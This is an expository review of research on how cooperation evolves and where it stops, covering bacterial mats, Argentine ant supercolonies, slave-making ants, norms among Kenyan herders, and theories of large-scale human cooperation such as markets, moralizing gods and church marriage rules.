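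Hammerschmidt and colleagues describe the fitness of lines as "decoupled" from the fitness of cells, and take this as a sign that the mats were turning into individuals. Three of the four later co-wrote Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, which qualifies that description. The fitness of the cells and the fitness of the group can't diverge when both are measured over the same period. A fast-growing cell may have many descendants on day six, but none on day nine if its line has died. The bacteria had traded growth within a mat for a better chance of surviving the whole cycle, and over several cycles this benefited the cells too.

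### Selection among lineages

Paul Rainey's laboratory, where this work began, has since continued the experiment. In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) took the winning line through ten more generations, both with its switch and with the repair gene restored. They kept some lines in the usual vials and others in vials twice as wide, where mats collapsed much more often. Lines with the switch died less often in both vial sizes. In the wide vials, a new switch evolved among the lines that had lost the original, through damage to a different repair gene. In the ordinary vials, however, the lines that kept the original switch did slightly worse over time.

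In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) ran a similar regime for three years. They started four populations of eight lines each, and again replaced every line that failed to change type with a random survivor. One population died out. In two others, successful lines evolved mutation rates at least 300 times higher across the whole genome. In the fourth, the mutations that changed the cells' type at first hit many different genes, then concentrated on a single regulatory gene, repeatedly turning it off and on. Eventually its lines came to rely on a short repeated stretch of DNA within that gene, where the mutation rate rose about 10,000-fold. Deaths per change of type fell from 26% to 10%.

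Each of those mutations had first spread because it helped the cell that carried it, turning that cell into the type that grew best at the time. Competition among lineages then preserved those whose mutation histories made the next change easier. Barnett and colleagues call their regime contrived because few natural populations face such strict replacement, although bacteria that must keep changing to escape an immune system may come close.

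Glass kept the lines apart, so cells never met cells from a rival mat, whereas ants regularly meet outsiders. These experiments therefore show how a group can become a unit, but not how its members would treat an outsider.

### How ants recognise their own colony

Waxy hydrocarbons cover an ant's body. In most species, nestmates pass them to one another until the whole colony shares an odour. Each ant remembers this odour, and *Discriminatory abilities of facultative slave-making ants and their slaves* (Włodarczyk, 2016) calls the memory a template. An ant compares others it meets with this template and attacks those that differ too much.

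Young ants have to acquire both the colony's odour and a memory of it. A newly emerged worker carries almost no scent, and *Neural Mechanisms and Information Processing in Recognition Systems* reports that other nests readily accepted such workers when experimenters moved them. Experimenters can also raise young workers of different species together as one colony. Within a few days a worker takes on the nest's odour, and another nest will no longer accept her. Her memory of the colony's odour keeps updating as that odour changes.

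An ordinary ant colony consists of a queen and her daughters, so shared odour is a good guide to kinship. Workers can favour their kin without detecting relatedness itself, by caring for the brood in the nest and keeping out ants that smell different.

### Two supercolonies in southern Europe

People accidentally carried the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, from South America to most parts of the world with a Mediterranean climate. There it forms supercolonies, networks of nests among which workers and queens move freely. A nest can contain many queens, and the ants mix so much that two workers from the same nest are hardly more alike genetically than two from anywhere else in the network. Moffett (2012) reports that the largest supercolony extends 1,000 km in California, 2,800 km in Australia and 6,000 km in Europe. The Californian part alone might contain a trillion ants.

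For *Evolution of supercolonies*, Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002) collected about 5,000 workers from one nest at each of 33 sites along the coast from Italy to the Spanish Atlantic. They put two workers from different sites in a small vial for ten minutes and scored their behavior without knowing where the ants came from. In 98% of 1,151 trials, the ants either fought fiercely or showed no hostility.

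Thirty of the sites belonged to one supercolony, and the other three, in eastern Spain, belonged to the Catalonian supercolony. Ants from different supercolonies fought to the death in 235 of 241 trials. Ants from the same supercolony never fought, even when they came from opposite ends of the range. Ants usually spend longer tapping a stranger with their antennae than a nestmate, but workers from different sites in a supercolony tapped each other about as often as workers from a single nest did (9.1 and 9.4 times in ten minutes).

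The researchers repeated the test after keeping the colonies in the same laboratory conditions for 6 and 18 months. By 18 months every worker had been born in the laboratory, and workers from the two supercolonies still killed each other. Food and nest material therefore can't explain the difference in odour, which must be largely inherited. Workers could still have learned to recognise their colony-mates, because each had grown up among them and could memorise their inherited odour. *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant*, a study of South African populations, supports the link between odour and violence. Ants from one nest had very different hydrocarbons from the rest and provoked the fiercest aggression.

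### Where the supercolonies came from

One explanation is that only a few ants made the crossing. If they brought only one or two versions of the genes behind the odour, all their descendants would smell alike and be unable to tell each other apart. On this account, cooperation spread because of which ants happened to make the crossing.

Giraud and colleagues tested this by looking at stretches of DNA unrelated to odour, which should have lost variety to the same degree. European ants had 28% fewer variants than ants from a native population. In simulations, a loss that small required at least 6 to 13 mated queens among the founders, too many for chance to be an easy explanation. Nests within the main supercolony also differed a good deal genetically, and these differences were unrelated to how their workers behaved towards each other.

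Giraud and colleagues proposed "genetic cleansing" instead. In a new country the ants escape many of their parasites and competitors, and nests become crowded. Workers from neighbouring colonies meet constantly, and colonies lose more workers to fighting. A colony with the most common odour has fewer enemies, so it loses fewer workers and grows faster. Rare odours disappear, and the common one becomes more of an advantage as it spreads. The evidence for this process is indirect because the researchers did not examine the odour genes.

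In 2002, biologists thought that native nests regularly attacked one another and that supercolonies were a product of invasion. In *Native Supercolonies of Unrelated Individuals in the Invasive Argentine Ant*, Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006) reported supercolonies 25 to 500 metres wide in the ants' native range in Argentina. In *Dynamics and genetic structure of Argentine ant supercolonies in their native range*, Vogel, Pedersen and colleagues (2009) counted eleven along a 3 km line, the smallest a metre across. The European supercolony is about 12,000 times as long as the largest native one, but its social life is much the same.

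This fits the explanation that Helanterä and colleagues (2009) prefer in *Unicolonial ants*, that a supercolony is a family that kept growing. Some colonies take in extra queens and spread by sending groups of workers on foot to start nests nearby. If the nests stay in touch, the family grows into a group of neighbouring nests, and in the right environment it can spread along a coastline. The workers go on doing what they did in a small colony, although the ants around them are no longer close kin. Genetic cleansing could still have helped some supercolonies grow at the expense of others. *The Evolution of Invasiveness in Garden Ants* combines the two ideas for another species, tracing its supercolonies to a series of changes in the native range that included less variable odours and an advantage for common odours.

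Szathmáry lists ant supercolonies as a "limited" transition, one that shares the usual features but has had no great effect on the tree of life. But they don't meet West and colleagues' first condition, because the parts of a supercolony don't need the whole. A few queens and workers carried in a shipment of goods can found a new population. The members of a supercolony cooperate in enormous numbers, but they depend on each other much less than the cells of a body do.

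### Whether the cooperation will last

A worker in a supercolony raises the young of ants that are nearly unrelated to her, so natural selection should stop favouring this care. Helanterä and colleagues expect worker behaviour to degrade as a result. Giraud and colleagues describe one way this could happen. A mutation that makes larvae develop into queens instead of workers would spread, because workers produced by other ants would raise those queens. Eventually the colony would have too few workers.

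The strength of this pressure depends on the scale of competition. Suppose that 90% of the ants in one supercolony carry a gene for helping, as do 10% of the ants in a rival of equal size. If all of them compete for the same places, relatedness within a supercolony is 0.64, and selection can easily favor help that lowers the helper's own fitness. If the rival disappears, each ant competes only with members of its own supercolony, and relatedness among them is zero if they mix randomly.

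In Argentina, rival supercolonies live close together. Vogel and colleagues compared samples from 1999 and 2005 and estimated that about a third of the supercolonies are replaced every year. A supercolony overrun by selfish queens would have few workers and would probably lose to its rivals, so Pedersen and colleagues think this competition slows the spread of selfish mutants. The European supercolony faces hardly any such competition because most of its members live hundreds of kilometres from the nearest rival.

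The ant family tree offers some support for the argument about decay. Species that form supercolonies are scattered across the tips of the tree, and *Societies Drifting Apart?* notes that none has a sister species that also forms them. This pattern would be expected if supercolonies evolve repeatedly but the species that form them die out before they can diversify. Helanterä and colleagues compare forming supercolonies to asexual reproduction, which also tends to succeed only in the short term. *Social Organization Is Associated With Relaxed Selection on Worker Genes in Highly Polygyne Ants* (Ferger and Tsutsui, 2025) linked colonies with very many queens to weaker selection on the genes that workers use. Weaker selection allows decay, but it does not by itself mean that workers become less helpful.

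Supercolonies might also avoid the predicted breakdown. If ants don't move far, neighbours will remain somewhat related, and workers might evolve to favour their own kin within the nest. The yellow crazy ant forms supercolonies whose workers are closely related, which gives selfish mutants less to gain. The European supercolony has shown no sign of collapse so far. *Pathogen evasion of social immunity* used ants collected from it in 2011, 2016 and 2022, and still describes it as a single network with constant exchange between nests. But a century is a short time for such a breakdown to occur, so the supercolony's survival is only weak evidence against the prediction.

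### Ants that raise another species' young

Slave-making ants, which rely on ants of other species to feed them and raise their brood, exploit the same recognition system. A young *Polyergus* queen has no odour when she enters a host colony's nest, so the workers don't detect her. She kills their queen and picks up the dead queen's hydrocarbons through contact. *Role of early experience in ant enslavement* describes how the workers then treat her as their mother. Her use of smell is very similar to what a reader worried about in the discussion of Ngo's post, where agents climb a tree and imitate the voice everyone obeys.

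Other slave-makers exploit learning. Queens of *Harpagoxenus* and *Protomognathus* drive all the adults out of a host nest and keep the brood. The young workers emerge with no memory of their own colony, learn the odour of the nest they emerge in, and work for that nest.

Enslavement may also make workers more tolerant in general. *The Effect of Social Parasitism by Polyergus breviceps on the Nestmate Recognition System of Its Host* reports that enslaved *Formica* workers are less aggressive than free ones. A slave grows up among ants of another species and slaves from several colonies. The researchers suggest that this variety may give her a broader template for recognizing nestmates, which more strangers fit, though other effects of captivity could contribute. If they are right, the range of companions an ant has early in life affects whom she later accepts, independently of selection on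 her ancestors.

A slave ant gains nothing by feeding her captor's young. She does so because her ancestors evolved to help in family colonies, where the ants that smelled right were nearly always kin. We can therefore predict that workers will help from the group in which helping was selected, but to predict whom they will help, we need to know which ants share the odour. When a parasite acquires the odour, or a colony spreads it along a continent's coast, workers can cooperate far beyond the kind of group in which helping evolved. Cooperation still ends abruptly where the odour changes. A worker from the Italian coast will accept a stranger from the Spanish Atlantic coast but fight to the death with one from Catalonia.

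## Kenyan herders and the reach of shared norms

Argentine ants accept distant strangers that carry the right odour, which is largely inherited. People also cooperate with strangers in large numbers, but they recognise a stranger as one of their group mostly by learned signs, such as language or dress. Some anthropologists think the cooperation itself also spread through learning. Under their theory, cultural group selection, a norm can spread because the groups that follow it outlast their rivals, absorb them or attract imitators. Selection then acts on whole societies, so people should help members of their own society more readily than outsiders, even members they have never met.

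### Why genes are a poor candidate

Selection between groups works only if the groups differ, as the two groups of ten did. Large neighbouring human populations almost never differ that much genetically, because people move and marry between them.

Population geneticists measure such differences with FST, the share of the total variation in a trait that lies between groups. Nautilus' *The Cultural Distances Between Us* gives the example of one population with only blue eyes and another with only brown eyes, where FST is 1. If both populations had the same mix, it would be 0. For two groups of equal size,

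FST = [½(p₁ − p̄)² + ½(p₂ − p̄)²] / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the proportions of each group with the trait and *p̄* is their average. The two groups of ten had an FST of 0.36. If 80% of one society and 50% of another accept some norm, FST for that norm is about 0.10.

Price's equation can be rearranged to show how large FST must be for helping to spread:

B / C > (1 − FST) / FST

*B* is the rise in a group's average fitness as it goes from no helpers to all helpers, and *C* is how much less fit a helper is than a non-helper in the same group. In the two groups of ten, *B* was 4 and *C* was 1.56. Their ratio of 2.6 exceeded the threshold of 1.8, so helpers gained. The formula assumes that each helper adds the same amount. *Why cultural distance can promote* describes this kind of altruism as perhaps the simplest conflict between individual and group interests, and therefore an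 extreme test of how a population is structured.

In a 2009 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared genetic and cultural FST between neighbouring countries. For culture, they used answers to World Values Survey questions on attitudes and beliefs. In *Unitary mindfulness in collective action*, the science writer Razib Khan put the paper's median values into the formula and got a threshold of about 14 for culture (FST of 0.066) and 312 for genes (FST of 0.003). A genetic tendency to help would have to benefit the group more than 300 times as much as it harmed the helper. Bell and colleagues add that they had good reasons to think their cultural figures were too low, in a passage quoted in Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis*.

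Bell and colleagues were less sure about the distant past. Small Pleistocene populations would have drifted apart genetically more than modern nations do. The economist Samuel Bowles had used a genetic FST of 0.076 for such groups, which would lower the threshold to about 12, slightly below the cultural one. Bell and colleagues doubted that neighbouring groups had ever differed so much, because they saw no sign of it in living populations. The case against genes is therefore strong for groups of many thousands, but weaker for the small bands in which people lived for most of their history.

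### How neighbours keep different norms

Migrants can't change their genes, but they can learn new customs. Khan gives the example of women who marry into a dominant culture and whose children speak only their father's language. The children get half their genes from their mother but may get almost none of her culture.

Whole groups can also adopt new norms. In the passage reproduced in MindBlog's *Prosociality in large human groups* (2009), Bell and colleagues suppose that a successful society absorbs a failed one and teaches its members the local ways. The newcomers' genes enter the population, which keeps genetic FST low, but their old norms disappear. Cultural selection can thus be strong, without anyone dying, where genetic selection between groups is weakest.

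Conformity helps maintain differences between groups because newcomers who copy the majority end up following local norms, whatever they believed before. Punishment discourages people from breaking a norm, even one that does the group little good, so two neighbouring groups can keep different rules for a long time. Imitation preserves these differences if people copy successful members of their own group, but reduces them if people copy a more successful neighbouring group. Copying a neighbouring group is also one of the main ways a useful norm spreads, so cultural group selection removes some of the variation it depends on.

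*Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* simulates agents evolving a capacity to internalise norms. As this capacity evolved, groups came to differ greatly in how much their members cooperated, while genetic differentiation between groups (FST) stayed small. Cooperation then rose sharply across the population.

### Nine clans in four peoples

Four peoples of northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, live by herding cattle, camels, sheep and goats. In dry seasons, they move their animals to the same pastures and wells. Neighbouring communities sometimes agree to share them, and sometimes steal one another's livestock or launch large armed raids. The winners take animals and may drive the losers off good grazing land.

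Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, describe how competition between groups might shape norms. Suppose one population forbids stealing livestock from anyone who follows the same rule, while another forbids stealing only from relatives. Members of the second population lose animals to each other, so it grows more slowly, loses people to the first, or adopts the first population's rule. No individual can make the switch alone, because anyone who stops stealing while everyone else continues is worse off. If this process is common, people should cooperate least between the groups whose norms differ most.

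Handley and Mathew surveyed 759 people from nine clans, three of them Turkana and two from each of the other peoples. They sampled the Turkana clans in three separate territories. Participants agreed or disagreed with 49 statements about cooperation, crime and punishment, raiding, family life and customs that might identify a group. The researchers calculated FST for each statement and averaged the results.

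| | FST | Gain to the group needed per unit a helper loses |
|---|---|---|
| Norms, between two of the four peoples | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10.5 to 3.7 |
| Norms, between clans of one people or between Turkana territories | 0.002 to 0.058 | About 500 to 16 |
| Genes, largest value among 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 0.002 | About 500 |

The last column applies the formula above to their figures. A norm that benefits a whole people has to pass a much lower threshold than one that benefits a clan at the expense of other clans. The theory therefore predicts loyalty to a people of up to a million, most of whom will never meet.

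To measure cooperation, the researchers read each person 16 short stories. In twelve, the main character could help a stranger, for instance by sharing a well. In the other four, the character could harm a stranger, for instance by stealing livestock. Some respondents heard that the stranger belonged to the character's own clan, others to another clan of the same ethnic group, and others to a different ethnic group. Respondents then said whether the character had acted rightly or wrongly.

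The herders approved of cooperation much less often when the two groups' norms differed more. An increase in FST, the measure of this difference, from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that a respondent would endorse cooperation. All 15 subgroups showed the same trend, and whether a story was about helping or about not harming made no significant difference. Norms about raiding predicted cooperation best, followed by customs that identify a group. The other three categories had no significant effect.

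Approval varied considerably between stories. Respondents were most willing to endorse sharing relief food with a hungry woman and helping an injured man get to hospital, and approval of these fell least when the people involved belonged to different groups. They were least willing to endorse trusting a stranger to sell a cow in town and bring back the money. Handley and Mathew suggest that the food and hospital stories aroused more sympathy, or that the norms came from the Kenyan state, which provides both relief food and hospital care.

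### How much the Kenyan result shows

The stories measured which acts people approve of, and people can approve of help without giving any. This was a reasonable choice because the researchers wanted to measure norms, but the results don't show how the same people would behave at a crowded well.

The way Handley and Mathew assigned FST is a more serious limitation. Nearly all respondents who heard about a stranger from a different people were not told which one, and these respondents were all assigned the same value, the average over all six pairs of peoples. Most of the contrast in the analysis is therefore between strangers from one's own people and strangers from another. The result is good evidence that approval drops at the ethnic boundary, but weak evidence that it drops further when the other people is more different.

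In a direct test of one pair, the Rendille and the Samburu, approval of cooperation did not follow similarity in norms. Rendille respondents who heard stories about a Samburu stranger approved of cooperation more often than those who heard about a stranger from another Rendille clan, even though the Rendille clans had more similar norms. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on staying friendly with the more powerful Samburu. Handley and Mathew think elders may have deliberately shaped the norms about cooperating with the Samburu. The alliance looks like ordinary reciprocity between peoples, and the cultural boundary did not prevent it.

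The Borana endorsed helping other peoples more than any other group did. The Borana in the sample live in an area where Islam has a strong influence and encourages generosity toward a wider range of people. For them, the relevant group may be larger than any the researchers measured.

Physical distance also complicates the result. Norms differ more between peoples that live further apart, and the correlation is so high (0.93) that a statistical model can't easily separate the effects of the two. Distance had no significant effect once the model included FST. Handley and Mathew point out that differences in raiding norms, the best predictor, were less correlated with distance (0.63), but they had not predicted in advance that raiding would matter most.

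### Turkana warriors and punishment

In an earlier study, *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare*, Mathew and Boyd (2011) looked at what people did as well as what they approved of. They interviewed 118 Turkana men and assembled a record of 88 recent raids. The Turkana have no central authority that could order anyone to fight, yet their raiding parties included several hundred warriors, most of whom were not relatives or everyday companions. The warriors ran a substantial risk of death, and the benefits went to the wider community.

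At least one man deserted in 43% of the raids, and in 45% someone behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The community then fined the offender or tied him to a tree and beat him. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, Mathew recruited nomadic herders as they visited a town near the ethnic border, because their settlements were too exposed to raids. She left out Turkana who had settled in the town, since they had mostly taken up other work or lost their herds.

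Turkana norms allow raids on other peoples but forbid them against fellow Turkana, who numbered about half a million. The ban protects Turkana who are unrelated strangers, but not nearby herders from other peoples who live in much the same way. Mathew and Boyd conclude that these norms benefit the ethnic group at the expense of smaller groups within it. This is close to the prediction in the first section that when groups compete for the same land, members should help each other and may gain by harming the rival group.

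The interviews show that raiders sometimes shirk and that other Turkana punish them. The interviews can't show how many men would join a raid without the threat of punishment, because the study had no comparison group of raiders who never faced it. Punishment also makes it harder to tell who is making a sacrifice, since a man who expects a beating if he stays home may have selfish reasons to go. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review, says that researchers generally regard this version of the theory as consistent with self-interest, because punishment makes the norm worth following.

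But someone has to do the punishing, and a person who cooperates but leaves punishment to others gets the same benefits while giving up less. Theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Paying people to punish can make matters worse. In the experiments reported in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025), people punished by someone who profited from it then contributed less to others. Alam and Rai attribute this to a penalty being a poorer sign of a shared norm when punishers profit.

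### Repeated dealings and rival groups

A rival explanation is that people evolved in small groups where they met the same companions repeatedly. On this account, helping a new acquaintance usually brought benefits later, so people today treat even a single encounter as the possible start of a long relationship. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) used the same set of models to test this explanation and competition between groups, first separately and then together.

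The simulated populations had 40 groups of 24 agents, who played a game in pairs. The first player gives the second any part of an endowment, the second gives something back, and each gift doubles in value when it is transferred. The pair earns the most in total if both give everything, but each player would earn more by keeping its own endowment. Each agent inherits one rule for its opening gift and another for responding to its partner's last gift. Escalators give back more than they received where they can, and pairs of them end up cooperating fully. De-escalators give back less, so their cooperation gradually stops.

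When pairs played 100 rounds and groups did not compete, escalators often took over at first. But once everyone gives the maximum, it no longer matters how strongly an agent would escalate, so that part of the rule drifts at random. The population then becomes vulnerable to what Efferson and colleagues call ambiguous reciprocity, a rule that responds to small gifts with larger ones and to large gifts with smaller ones. An agent might give 30% of its endowment after receiving nothing and 70% after receiving everything. Two such agents end up giving 50% each. These agents spread, but de-escalators then replace them and cooperation collapses. Cooperation survived only when the simulations excluded ambiguous rules from the start.

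Competition between groups alone did little better. It produced cooperation only if few agents migrated, richer groups were very likely to win, and agents migrated before playing. Agents that migrated after playing took their gains from cooperation with them, sometimes to a rival group. A winning group also replaced the loser with an offshoot of itself, so if groups stayed in place, a cooperative group's next opponent was often its own equally cooperative offshoot, and it lost its advantage. The bacteria under local competition had the same problem, but between individuals instead of groups.

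Repeated play and competition between groups together often sustained cooperation under conditions in which neither could sustain it alone. Repeated play made a cooperative group possible, and competition removed groups in which cooperation was starting to fail. Large differences between groups weren't necessary, since only about 4–7% of the variation in strategies lay between groups, less than the cultural variation between any two of the Kenyan peoples. The combination did not work in every setting, but it was far less sensitive to the details than either mechanism alone.

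Agents in these combined models opened generously and escalated with members of their own group. With outsiders, they opened with small gifts and de-escalated. Dealings with outsiders had little effect on an agent's fitness, so selection on the outsider rule was weak and some of it drifted. The worst an agent could do to an outsider was give nothing, so the models cannot show whether the same pressures would produce attacks.

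### An experiment in Papua New Guinea

Efferson and colleagues then had people play the game once, for money. The players belonged to two farming groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka. The groups live about 30 km apart and had no memory of fighting each other. Each player received five kina, about half a good day's wage for a labourer. Players learned only which group their partner came from. The second player chose a response to every possible gift before learning the actual one.

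First players gave considerably more to partners from their own group. Second players escalated after a gift from their own group and de-escalated after one from the other group, the same pattern the combined models had produced. About 70 people played each role, half of them with a partner from the other group.

Many theories predict that people will favour their own group, so that finding does little to distinguish between those theories. The contrast between escalation and de-escalation is more specific, and only the combined models reliably predicted it. Still, a match between a simulation and one experiment with two groups is indirect evidence about how the disposition arose. The experiment gives more direct evidence about the disposition's scope, because players were guarded with outsiders who had never been their enemies. They did not need to remember a conflict to treat outsiders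 differently from their own group.

### The dispute over cultural group selection

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked group selection, including its cultural form, in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, a 2012 essay for the online magazine Edge. He argued that natural selection works on things that make many copies of themselves, as genes do. A successful society may grow rich or conquer its neighbours, but it doesn't leave thousands of near-identical offspring. He also argued that reciprocity, reputation and coercion can explain why people make sacrifices for their groups.

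In the same debate, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Too late* that models of competition between groups had already proved useful. He compared rejecting them to "banning spherical coordinates" because one prefers to reason in Cartesian ones. Theorists don't need discrete copies to describe evolution, because many of their models, even in genetics, track traits that vary continuously. This answers Pinker's objection about copying, but it doesn't show that cultural group selection produced any particular norm, which is an empirical question.

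Other evidence supports reciprocity. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people punish to uphold a group norm or to get better treatment for themselves. Wherever the two explanations predicted different behaviour, people behaved as the self-interested one predicted. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) uses models to argue that modest amounts of punishment can produce a lot of cooperation through ordinary individual selection. If so, selection between peoples is not needed to explain the Turkana beatings.

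The models of Efferson and colleagues are evidence against the simplest version of this view, since repeated dealings alone failed to sustain cooperation even between two agents. The models don't include partner choice, in which people keep generous partners and leave stingy ones, because the simulated pairs formed at random and could not break up. People who can choose their companions have another reason to be generous that doesn't depend on how their group fares against others.

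Handley and Mathew use the raids to argue against the rival accounts. In one Turkana territory, raiding causes half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders periodically try to negotiate peace. Handley and Mathew argue that if people simply adopted norms that benefited them, they should have extended the ban on cattle theft to their neighbours long ago. This is a fair objection to accounts in which people arrive at good rules by bargaining. But punishment can sustain harmful norms as well as useful ones, so the survival of raiding does not show that it helped the Turkana outcompete other groups.

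### Competition or a marked boundary

Ross and Atkinson (2016), in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure*, object to the use of FST. If customs change gradually across a landscape, two distant samples will have a high FST even though no boundary separates them. There would be no distinct groups for selection to act on. The steep drop in approval between Kenyan peoples suggests a real social boundary, but the boundary could have origins other than group-level selection. People may learn whom to trust from their parents, or use shared customs to judge who will follow the same rules.

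Handley and Mathew reply that shared rules make coordination easier, but that their stories involved giving something up, which people have reason to avoid even when they understand each other perfectly. They also argue against the theory that people evolved among familiar companions and treat strangers the same way. Familiarity should fade with distance, yet distance had no significant effect. This result is not conclusive, because distance and culture overlap too much. Handley and Mathew acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish norms that spread through competition from norms that people invented because an older history of competition had shaped their psychology.

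The Kenyan data do not record which groups grew, split or absorbed others because of their norms. Handley and Mathew consider a study of business firms the most direct earlier support for the theory, because it found that stronger competition between firms increased cooperation within them. But the study did not measure cultural differences, and firms have managers and formal rules that the herders lack. A direct test in Kenya would require following the same peoples for decades and recording how their norms changed as they gained and lost herds, pasture and members.

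## Cooperation among millions of strangers

The Kenyan herders approved of helping strangers from their own people much more often than helping strangers from other peoples. Yet many modern states contain dozens of peoples, and their citizens trade with, lend to and give blood for strangers whose origins they never learn. Some people also send money to foreigners, or stop eating meat for the sake of animals. This wider concern is hard to explain if the scale at which groups compete determines whom people help, because foreigners may belong to rival groups and farm animals never belonged to any group that competed alongside ours.

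Researchers have proposed several causes of cooperation among millions of strangers, mainly markets, religions with watchful gods, weaker family ties and war between states. These explanations could all be partly right, and some researchers defend more than one.

### Markets and fair offers

People who buy most of their food have to deal with others they hardly know. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that markets work better where people treat these trading partners fairly, and that people who trade a lot come to treat fairness as a rule, even when nobody will repay them.

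Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues tested this in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010). More than 2,000 people in 15 societies, from hunter-gatherers to wage earners in rural Missouri, played games with about a day's wage at stake. In the dictator game, one player divides the money and an anonymous partner has to accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the partner can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In a third game, an onlooker can pay to fine a stingy player. The researchers measured market integration as the share of calories a community bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered.

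Average offers in the dictator game ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly half. The researchers' statistical model predicted that people in a society that buys all its food and follows Islam or Christianity would offer about 23 percentage points more in this game than people in a society that buys no food and follows a local religion. The predicted difference was about 20 points in the ultimatum game and 11 in the third game.

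Fair people might build markets or move to places that have them, so the correlation alone doesn't show that markets make people fair. The review *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* describes a partial check in 57 Ethiopian communities, where customary rights tie people to their land. Market integration and fairness towards anonymous partners were still correlated there, so migration is not the explanation. However, *Market interactions, trust and reciprocity* reports that one researcher, Tracer, found only weak support for a link between the two.

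The anonymous partners in Henrich's games lived in the same community as the players, so the games measured fairness to unidentified neighbours, not to foreigners. If the market explanation is right, people's fairness should extend to the kinds of people they trade with, who can include members of rival groups. Trade itself is compatible with the theory of group competition, because both sides gain. But someone who gives money to an anonymous partner in a single game gets nothing back, so a habit that benefits people in the market seems to persist even when it brings them no benefit.

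### Gods who watch and punish

Another proposal is that belief in gods who know what people do and punish them for it made strangers more trustworthy. In *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*, Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in eight communities, including Fijian villagers and Tanzanian hunter-gatherers. The *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project* contains records for 591 participants.

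Each player had 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours. Before each roll, the player silently chose a cup. The player was supposed to put a coin in the chosen cup if the die showed one colour, and in the other cup if it showed the second colour. In one version, the player received the money in one cup and a distant stranger of the same religion received the money in the other. In another version, a local member of that religion received the player's share.

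Nobody else knew which cup the player had chosen, so cheating was easy and safe. An honest player ends up with 10 to 20 coins in each cup about 95% of the time, so the researchers couldn't identify individual cheats and could only compare averages. Players who thought their god knew more and punished more gave more coins to the distant stranger.

Later work has weakened the case. *Gods are watching and so what?* used the same kind of game in 15 cultures to test whether people gave more if they described their god as concerned with morality. They did in some places, but not reliably across cultures. This is a slightly different test, because a god can punish people without caring much about morality. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large-scale cooperation driven by reputation, not fear of divine punishment*, ran a donation game with 501 people in 17 communities in northwestern China. People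 in small, stable communities gave more, which Ge and colleagues attribute to concern for reputation.

Historians and anthropologists also disagree about whether such gods came before or after large states. If belief in them made large states possible, it should have come first. In 2019, a team including Harvey Whitehouse and Peter Turchin reported the opposite in *Nature*. According to a Scimex press release, *Belief in moral gods didn't bring us together*, societies usually adopted moralizing gods after their populations reached a million. Critics then showed that the result depended on treating missing historical records as evidence that a society lacked such gods, and the team retracted the paper in 2021.

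Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the question with new measures in *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions*. They again concluded that moralizing religious beliefs did not drive the growth of societies, and found that warfare, supported by available resources, contributed to both. Their conclusion no longer depends on the retracted analysis, but many of the same researchers produced it, and the early record still has gaps.

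Even if the original experiment is right, it covers only strangers who shared the player's religion, and no version of the game included an unbeliever. A shared god would then work as a recognition cue, though one that people can acquire by converting.

### Cousin marriage and trust in strangers

In late antiquity, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church began to forbid marriages between relatives. Early in the second millennium, the ban reached sixth cousins. The Church also opposed polygamy and arranged marriages, ended legal adoption, and often required newly married couples to set up their own households.

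Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, argue that these rules had broken up Europe's clans by 1500, and centuries earlier in some regions. A child who grows up among many interdependent relatives learns to be loyal to them and obey the elders, while one from a small independent household has more reason to learn how to deal with strangers.

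The researchers estimated how long each country's population had lived under the medieval Church, allowing for later migration. They compared this with a survey measure of how much people trust strangers, foreigners and followers of other religions relative to family, friends and neighbours. An extra 500 years under the Western Church was associated with about 0.9 standard deviations more trust in outsiders. Time under the Eastern Church, which never adopted the broad ban on cousin marriage, showed no such association, although fewer countries had been exposed to it.

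Countries differ in many other ways, so Schulz and colleagues also compared places within countries. In Italy, provinces with twice the rate of cousin marriage collected about eight fewer bags of donated blood per 1,000 people, against an average of about 28. The difference remained after they accounted for schooling and for the old boundaries of the kingdoms of Naples and Sicily, so the contrast between north and south does not fully explain it.

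The researchers then looked at adults who were born in Europe to immigrant parents. Among people born in the same European country, those whose mothers came from places with stronger kin ties trusted strangers less. Because they had all grown up under the same national laws and institutions, the difference probably reached them through their families. The difference was modest. A one standard deviation increase in the strength of kin ties was associated with a change of 8% to 12% of a standard deviation in the four attitudes measured.

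Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that history offers no decisive natural experiment, but the within-country comparisons make it harder to attribute the whole pattern to wealth or government. If their explanation is right, Europeans came to trust strangers more because a smaller group, the clan, lost influence over them. That could happen without a larger group winning any competition. Towns or businesses that relied on impersonal trust might later have outcompeted those that relied on relatives, but the data don't show whether they did.

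### War and the growth of states

Turchin, an ecologist who turned to the mathematical study of history, explains large-scale cooperation mainly through competition between groups. A state needs institutions that help millions of people cooperate, such as professional bureaucracies and formal education. Each province or community bears some of the burden, but the state as a whole gets most of the benefit. He theorizes that war preserved these institutions by eliminating states that lacked them.

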